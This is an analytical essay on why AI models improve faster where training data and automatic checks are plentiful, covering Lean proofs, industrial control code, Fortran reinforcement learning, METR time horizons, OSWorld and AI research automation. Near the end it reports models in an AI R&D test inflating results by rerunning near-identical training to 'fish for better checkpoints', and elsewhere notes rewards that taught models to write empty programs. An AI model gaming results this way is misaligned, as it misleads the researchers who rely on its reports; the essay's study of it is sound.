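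Timing a kernel is simple, but the scorer compares outputs for only some inputs, so a wrong kernel can pass. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) cites a survey that found KernelBench overestimated correctness by 31% on its first level, which consists of single operations. A model trained on such a test would sometimes be rewarded for wrong kernels. Lean's proof checker, by contrast, almost never accepts an invalid proof.

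### Visual taste and maintainability

Plenty of public material exists on both web design and ordinary programming, but no automatic test can determine whether a page is beautiful or whether other programmers will find the code easy to change.

Models have improved somewhat at web design. Newer models win more votes in Code Arena, although voters judge how a page works as well as how it looks. In experiments, rewards from vision-language models also raised scores for appearance. Models' tendency to produce similar designs seems harder to remove. Four months after Anthropic described its models' purple gradients, OpenAI was still warning that GPT-5.4's designs could be generic. Newer models may produce more varied designs.

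Training on people's preferences could make designs more alike. Suppose 60% of people prefer a café's website in style A and 40% prefer style B. A model that always uses style A pleases 60% of judges, while one that uses each style as often as people prefer it pleases only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). A reward based on those judgements would therefore favour using style A every time. Adding more web pages to the training data would not correct this.

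Maintainability is difficult to check because its effects appear late. Badly organised code can pass every test today and still make it hard to add a feature a year later. In the Rails test, for example, Claude Opus 5 completed most of the small tasks but left out most of the recommended Rails functions. Programs written without those functions may work just as well at first but leave the next programmer with more code to read.

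The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme example, although Lean is not a common language. Five days after Alpöge released it, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that both versions passed all the checks. Lean's check confirmed that the original was correct but did not reward keeping the proof short.

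The shorter proof also shows that models can improve such code once someone asks for a measurable result. Length is easy to measure, and Lean could confirm after each change that the proof was still valid. But length is only a rough guide to readability. Sernau's group also posted a "readable" edition that is about four times as long as the compact one.

Developers could check maintainability by giving a finished project to a second agent, asking it to add several features, and counting how many existing ones break. Web-Bench is similar in that the 20 tasks in each project build on one another. This kind of test takes far longer than clicking a button, and it covers only the changes its author thought of. The current evidence on maintainability consists of single observations, which cannot show whether it has improved from one model to the next.

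### Industrial control code

Factories run their machines with programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that repeat a cycle called a scan. In each scan, the controller reads its sensors, runs the program once and sets its outputs. A program that counts button presses would compare the button's state in each scan with its state in the previous one, as the Arduino version does. Engineers often write these programs in a language called Structured Text, and manufacturers add their own functions and tools.

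Public examples of Structured Text are scarce. For *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected code from GitHub and existing research collections, and found only 591 programs that might serve as reference solutions. They used 301 of them in their benchmark, CycleBench, and more than half of those 301 came from three repositories.

The models nevertheless did quite well. GPT-5.5, which was no longer the newest model when the researchers tested it in September 2026, wrote correct programs for 84% of tasks in a single attempt. Across eight models and four methods, 84% of programs compiled and 72% behaved correctly. Most tasks were short, and the median reference program had 29 lines. In a single attempt, the models were right 87% of the time when the reference program had at most 20 lines, but only 49% of the time when it had more than 80.

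CycleBench, which compares outputs after every scan, also shows how easily a check can miss faults in this kind of code. Of the 157 faulty programs the researchers examined, 98 would have passed a test that looked only at the final scan. In one of them, four on-off outputs had the wrong pattern for two scans, which can be long enough to start a factory motor, before a reset restored the right values.

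Checking what the machines do requires a model of the factory. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates a factory, including the positions of the machines and the objects they move. In one example, a program sends a gripper the command to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift rises without the object. The commands come in the right order, so the program would pass a check of the order alone.

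GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases, which involve one basic function, and 84% of the medium ones, which combine several functions of one job, but only 25% of the hard ones, where independent jobs share equipment. In the hard cases about controlling movement, its programs broke a safety rule in 65% of runs.

Kim and colleagues also tried four systems that check and repair their own programs, all using GPT-5.5. None was consistently better than the model alone. One program failed because it waited for confirmation that a receiver had the object before releasing it, but the receiver could confirm this only after the release. The system had written the same mistake into its tests, so the program passed them. A stronger check would have to run the program on the machine, or at least on an accurate simulation of it.

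Missing information is easier to supply while the model works. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) notes that models that can look up the right documents can write code that meets a manufacturer's requirements and usually compiles. But the paper's system keeps an engineer in control of every step that affects real equipment.

### Other differences between the domains

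Lean proofs and the hardest control tasks both have little data. Models get excellent results on Lean proofs, where checks are strong, but poor results on the control tasks, where checks are hard to run. This suggests that checks matter more than data, but the two domains differ in other ways.

General reasoning ability helps models work in Lean. Moalla et al. and Ganguly et al. used ordinary commercial models without training them further on Lean. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap, general-purpose open model, solved 43 of the doctoral-level algebra problems, while Leanstral 1.5, a model trained for Lean, solved 34. The companies that built the general models may have included Lean in their training, but those models were also trained on a great deal of ordinary mathematics. Lean therefore has little data only if we ignore textbooks and papers. There is no comparable literature on how a particular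 factory works.

The published scores also compare an agent that could keep working on a problem in one domain with a model that got a single attempt in the other. Moalla and colleagues spent $38 per problem on the algebra problems with GPT-5.6 Sol, and their longest single attempt at any proof took 95 hours. Kim and colleagues gave each model one reply per program, with no tools and no chance to correct mistakes. GPT-5.5 might have done much better on the factory tasks if it could have seen the simulated lift rise without the object and tried again.

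Synthetic data, examples that models produce themselves, are a deeper problem for the comparison, because a strong check can turn a shortage of data into a surplus. Once Lean accepts a model's proof, developers can train the next model on it without asking a mathematician to read it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about nine times as many lines as Mathlib. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) puts OpenAI's library of Lean proofs at 26 million lines. Developers can make new problems in the same way. Ganguly and colleagues generated more than 11,000 statements about programs without expert help, and suggest using them as rewards in reinforcement learning.

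Lean may therefore soon move to the top row of the table because of its checks. Industrial control code cannot move up as easily. A model can write many programs for a factory, but nobody can tell which ones to keep without a good simulation.

### Why training stalls without a first success

Data and checks may work in sequence. Pretraining on data gives a model enough knowledge to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then uses checks to make those successes more common. If so, even a strong check helps little when the model never succeeds, and a model with plenty of data keeps making the same mistakes if it has no check.

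In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) tested part of this by adding strong checks to languages with little public code. They took problems from programming contests and judged each program only by what it printed for given inputs, so the same tests worked in any language. They then trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, separately in five languages. One was Fortran, an old language that scientists still use. The Stack v2 has about 2 gigabytes of Fortran code, a hundredth as much as it has for Python.

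The model made 32 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. As in WebCoder's training, the model learned from each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If all 32 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. If one succeeds, the average is 1/32 and the standard deviation is about 0.174. The successful attempt has an advantage of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.2, so training pushes the model strongly towards the program that worked.

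If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^32

| Success rate of one attempt | Problems with at least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 0.09% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 27.5% |
| 6.64% | 88.9% |

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues measured a 0.09% success rate for the untrained model in Fortran. At that rate, the model would learn nothing from about 97% of problems, and the real share would be higher because successes tend to cluster on the easiest problems. But across 5,369 problems, it still produced 158 correct programs in about 172,000 attempts. At a success rate of 0.001%, it would have produced only one or two.

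The model's success rate averaged only 6.64% over the course of training, but that gave it about 11,400 correct programs to learn from, enough to raise its Fortran score on a separate test from 0% to 15%. Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, scored 6%. When the researchers instead trained the same small model to imitate almost 2,000 Fortran solutions written by Claude, it reached only 3%.

At the start, the researchers asked a stronger model to review the model's faulty Fortran programs and write advice, which they included with every training problem but left out of the final test. Two smaller models did not improve at all. The researchers suggest that the problems may have been too hard for them, as the calculation would predict.

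Rewarding partial success to avoid the stall can teach a model the wrong thing. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues rewarded programs that ran without errors, the models tended to learn to write empty ones. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gave partial credit in Dafny, a language whose compiler can check proofs about a program. The average reward rose quickly, but according to the paper, this does not establish that the model had become better at writing programs that pass the full check.

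The calculation also suggests why a little more data can help much more at first than later. Raising the success rate from 0.001% to 1% makes problems with at least one success about 860 times as common, while raising it from 1% to 10% makes them only about 3.5 times as common. Models would have passed 1% early in web development because they had seen so many web pages. But they passed it in Fortran with a hundredth of the data they had for Python, so many desktop toolkits may have enough public code for training to begin if someone builds the checks.

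### An experiment that would separate the two

Researchers could test the effects of data and checks directly by training four copies of one model and varying the two factors independently. They could invent a toolkit for building graphical interfaces, so that no examples of it would already be on the internet. Two copies would be pretrained on many examples of the toolkit and two on very few. Within each pair, one copy would then be trained with rewards from tests that run the program and click its buttons, and the other with rewards from a judge that only reads the code. All four would get the same computing power and number of attempts, and the researchers would score them on hidden tests.

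The scores would show how much data and checks each contribute, and also whether they help more together than separately:

Interaction = (both − data only) − (checks only − neither)

Suppose a model with neither plentiful data nor good checks scored 2%, one with only good checks 4%, one with only plentiful data 30%, and one with both 70%. Good checks would then add 40 points with plentiful data but only 2 without it. The interaction would be 38 points, or about 1.0 in log-odds, and positive on both scales, as the combined view predicts. If the model with only good checks scored nearly as high as the one with both, data would matter much less than people think.

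The closest existing study is Zhang, Neubig and Yue's *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They trained small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic word problems, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The training data had many problems of up to 20 steps with one kind of story, but few or none with the other kind, and those had only two steps. They then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on both kinds.

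When the rare kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to make the models good at it. At 1%, they learned to solve even its 20-step problems, so reinforcement learning needed only a little data to build on. It extended the models' abilities most when the practice problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining. On problems that pretraining had already covered well, practice made the models more reliable but did not enable them to solve new ones.

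In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the pretraining data the same and changed the reward. Checking every step of the solution as well as the answer raised pass@1 on harder problems by 4 to 5%. But they did not vary the data and the reward together, so we can't tell from their study whether a better check helps a model more when it has seen more examples. The models had only 100 million parameters, and the 1% threshold may be very different for larger models that write real programs.

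## What the uneven pace says about AI capabilities

If models improve fastest where examples and checks are plentiful, they should be strong at some tasks and weak at others that people would consider very similar. A model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses across different kinds of tasks is its capability profile, and people who write about AI usually call an uneven profile "jagged".

### The jagged frontier

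The term "jagged technological frontier" became popular through a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 realistic tasks, such as proposing and marketing a new product, those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster. On another task, which involved advising a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task jagged because both kinds seemed about equally hard.

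That experiment measured people working with a model, and some of the harm may have come from consultants trusting wrong answers. Writers now apply the word to the models themselves. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. Mollick, who also worked on the 2023 experiment, considers Claude Fable 5.2 almost AGI but still well behind people in parts of many tasks. These gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts, so they are harder to describe. They are presumably also harder to find, since a few trick questions won't expose them.

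### From web development to other work

The argument from web development to AI in general starts with the claim that training examples and ways to check output drive progress. Training experiments on web pages support this claim for small models. The comparison of Lean with factory control also supports it, but those two domains differ in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

The argument also assumes that the availability of examples and checks for a task depends little on how hard people find the task. This seems right for the press-counter. Browsers have a DOM and factories keep their code private for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to count presses.

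How difficult people find a task seems to help predict which tasks of one kind a model will fail, but it is a much weaker guide to how the model will do on a different kind. Within one kind of work, models usually fail the tasks that take people longest, as the results for short and long Python repairs showed. It would therefore be too strong to conclude that models' strengths depend on examples and checks rather than on human ideas of difficulty.

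### Time horizons in different domains

METR has measured both parts of this. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

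To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The table applies this formula to two imaginary models.

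| Time a person needs | Success with a 100-minute horizon | Success with a 2-minute horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 65% |
| 10 minutes | 88% | 20% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 3% |

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used published scores on nine benchmarks to estimate models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete about half the time. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. In visual computer use, where an agent operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

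However, computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate in 2025. A horizon 50 times shorter is about 5.6 doublings behind, or nearly two years at one doubling every four months, which matches METR's estimate of the lag. Self-driving cars improved more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months, but METR measured them by a different method.

The reason for the short horizons in computer use is uncertain. The OSWorld paper, which introduced the main benchmark for computer use, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were about as short on WebArena, where agents could read the DOM instead of judging positions on a screen. Models had difficulty using these pages even though scripts can easily read and check them.

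The time a task takes people closely predicts whether models will succeed in programming contests, but hardly predicts it at all for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes long and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. In a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price a client offered did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed.

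METR's figure for visual computer use is especially rough. OSWorld's published scores did not separate short tasks from long ones, so METR had to assume that β was 0.6 there too. The choice of benchmarks limits the comparison more. As METR notes, benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. The comparison leaves out most work that can't be checked cheaply, where models should be weakest relative to their other abilities.

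### Computer use in late 2026

Models now do very well on the short tasks that METR used. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results for a corrected version of OSWorld, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent at 90.2% in August. People completed about 72% of the original tasks, although the corrections make that comparison inexact.

Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong have since built a much harder test. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), its tasks take agents more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the earlier test, and most require information from at least two programs or services. Epoch AI puts the median time for a skilled person to complete a task at about 1.6 hours. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and the strict score counts a task only if the agent passes all of them.

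Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when the OSWorld 2.0 test launched in June, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the test, now lists Claude Opus 5 first on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, with 44.3%. Opus 5 scored 77.7% when partly finished tasks counted, so it must have earned about 60% of the available credit on the tasks it failed.

Scores for newer models are hard to compare with these. Steel.dev, which tracks such results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% on the strict score and 77.9% with partial credit, but Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading. On a subset of the tasks, OpenAI reports partial credit of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes.

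METR's formula gives a rough idea of the progress since 2025. If every task took the median 1.6 hours and β were 0.6, a success rate of 44.3% would mean a horizon of about 74 minutes, up from around two minutes in March 2025. The horizon would have doubled about five times in roughly a year and a half, or once every three to four months, which is within the range METR found for other domains.

Computer use may still be about as far behind software as before. By the same calculation, GPT-5.6 Sol's strict score of 27.3% gives it a computer-use horizon of about half an hour. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's horizon on software tasks, but the result depended heavily on how it treated some of the runs. R&D World reports that leaving those runs out gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an uncertainty interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Even 13 hours would be about 25 times the computer-use horizon.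 METR does not consider any of its estimates for this model robust, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

Some of the old weaknesses remain. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) when judges assessed each step towards the goal, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. Models also still made mistakes with clicks. Snorkel AI describes agents that repeat earlier work or follow outdated plans because they lose track of information that has changed or is not on the screen. Models had similar trouble with changing information when they built websites for Vision2Web, so a model that writes web applications well may not use them well.

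### One factor behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, so the domain may matter less than the evidence so far suggests. In 2024, researchers at Stanford and the University of Toronto compared dozens of open models on standard benchmarks and found that a single component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in their scores. If general ability explains that much, progress on web pages and on firmware (the software stored in a device) could have largely the same cause.

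Success on unfamiliar tasks also supports this view. Fortune (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3 as a benchmark of reasoning in situations a model has not encountered before. Abundant examples should help little on such a test, yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for the model.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, or ECI, expresses general ability as one number for each model. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three quantities, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out:

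Predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

A single factor can describe how models differ from one another even when each model's results vary between tasks. Suppose a web benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and an embedded one 150, and α is 0.1 for both.

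| Model | Web | Embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Older, capability 130 | 50% | 12% |
| Newer, capability 150 | 88% | 50% |

One number for each model reproduces all four scores exactly, so general ability explains every difference between the two models. Both still score 38 points lower on embedded work. The index accounts for that gap by giving the benchmarks different difficulties, but it doesn't explain why one is harder. Embedded work may lack examples or checks, or its tasks may just be longer.

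General ability is a greater challenge to the claim that web development has advanced faster. In this example, both scores rise by the same amount in log-odds, as the scores for repairing Python and visual JavaScript nearly did between two recent Claude models. Web development would advance faster in log-odds only if the benchmarks had different values of α or if models gained some ability that helps with web pages but not with firmware.

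Models have some narrower abilities as well. If only general ability mattered, the more capable of two models would lead on every benchmark. Google's Gemini 4 Argon beats Muse Wonder by 46.0% to 38.3% on Snorkel AI's legal tasks, but Muse Wonder leads by 27.8% to 19.5% on Snorkel's manufacturing tasks. Both differences are fairly large, so chance probably doesn't explain the reversal.

The common factor may also partly reflect when each model was made. Newer models have usually had more computing power, better data and more training on many kinds of task, so their scores on different tests rise together, much as a child's height and vocabulary do. This correlation doesn't show that making a model better at building web pages makes it better at anything else.

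Epoch AI also calculates the index separately for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It keeps the difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one domain. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, but worse on other things. The separate scores can show a model's relative strengths, or a sudden jump in one domain.

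Versions of the index for specific domains cannot show which domain has progressed faster over the long run, because the method makes them all rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The software version also combines all kinds of programming, so it does not separate web development from the rest. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a newer benchmark, reports separate scores for different kinds of software work, but it has no web development category. Its categories are implementation, performance, scientific computing, visual reasoning and AI research.

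### Whether skill carries over to work that is hard to check

General ability matters most for tasks that nobody can check easily. If practice on checkable problems makes a model better at everything, its weak areas should improve without special training. Otherwise, they may stay weak until someone builds a way to check the model's work in them.

METR's results suggest that skill gained on clean tasks carries over only partly to messy ones. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. These results measure only the level of performance, so practice on clean tasks could still be improving performance on messy ones from a lower starting point.

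The dispute over automating AI research is a useful case because such research combines work that is easy to check, such as making a program run, with decisions about what is worth trying. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that progress in mathematics previews what will happen in AI research. In 2024, models could barely solve high-school competition problems. In 2026, one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

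Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics, but thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, and a proof is often valuable for the ideas it leads to. AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models better, even if nobody understands why they work. Persistence and wide reading could produce many such methods. Patel's argument therefore doesn't depend on skill carrying over very far to other domains, because it treats much of AI research as another domain where results can be checked well.

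Epoch AI tested this more directly by giving Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each to invent a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had no internet access and had to do everything themselves, from finding an idea to running and interpreting the experiments. The researchers compared the results with a method in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

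Neither model came close to matching the published method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain, but its approach slowed training. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the extra time and excluding improvements that broke the task's rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

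Both models also made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. This works because training results vary by chance, so the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Repeating a check in Lean doesn't help, since a wrong proof fails every time.

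AI researchers can therefore check their work, but less well than Patel's comparison with mathematics suggests. Each experiment uses expensive computing time and gives a noisy result, and a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one. In these respects, AI research is more like testing firmware on real boards than proving theorems, though it requires no physical setup.

The test is limited because it used one published method as its target, and newer models came out before Owen and Bye finished writing. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it apparently remembered the published method and rebuilt part of it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Knowing the method was not enough to solve the task, so coming up with ideas was not the only difficulty. Prime Intellect, an AI company, also ran autonomous research projects with recent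 models and found no fundamentally new method, although some models chose and carried out experiments much better than others.

AI does seem to be speeding up research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's November study of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research work. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result if the models mainly do the engineering. *Technical primer*, published on 30 November by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes such a division of labour. Agents write code and run experiments, and in some projects they test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

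Neither side has shown how far skill carries over. Patel's evidence comes from a domain where answers can be checked almost perfectly, and Epoch AI's comes from models that were already a generation old. In a later discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also agreed that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity. Epoch AI plans to repeat its test. Higher scores on new target papers that the models have not seen would be better evidence of carry-over than further success in mathematics, provided developers have not trained the models on similar tasks.

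### Forecasts and tests

A striking web demonstration is weak evidence for someone choosing a model to write firmware. It is some evidence, because a model that can build a complicated site is probably recent and generally capable, but it doesn't show how hard firmware is for models. It is also a single result that somebody selected, usually shown without the failed attempts.

The buyer would learn more from a small test on the actual work, such as giving the model twenty of their own firmware tasks and running each program on the real board. Twenty successes would be encouraging but would not prove that the model is reliable, since a model that fails 14% of the time would still pass all twenty about 5% of the time. For a washing machine that must not overfill, the buyer would need many more tests, aimed at unusual conditions.

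Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a present weakness will last. In early 2025, computer use looked like a basic limitation of language models, with time horizons of a couple of minutes. Companies then bought or built copies of websites where agents could practise, and time horizons passed an hour. Researchers are still building more practice environments. 机器之心's *「假电脑」教AI用电脑，出的题连GPT-6 Astra都做不对* (2026) reports on simulated computers from Microsoft Research and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, with tasks that even GPT-6 Astra fails. The practice environments may not have caused all of the improvement, since other domains advanced at similar rates over the same period.

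Embedded software could follow the same course now that simulators such as EmbedGym can test programs automatically. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions three working electronic devices that the model designed from scratch. These are the company's own examples, with no count of failed designs, but they suggest that work with physical parts is within reach. Forecasters predicting when models will become good at a particular kind of firmware should therefore consider whether an accurate simulator exists for it, as well as how models score today.

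Tests are scarcest for the domains where models are strongest and weakest. METR warns that its software tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it can no longer track the strongest models well in one of their best domains. There are no comparable scores over several years for desktop programs or most industrial control code. Forecasts therefore have to rely mostly on the domains in between, where models are good enough for the tests to be informative but still fail often enough for scores to rise.
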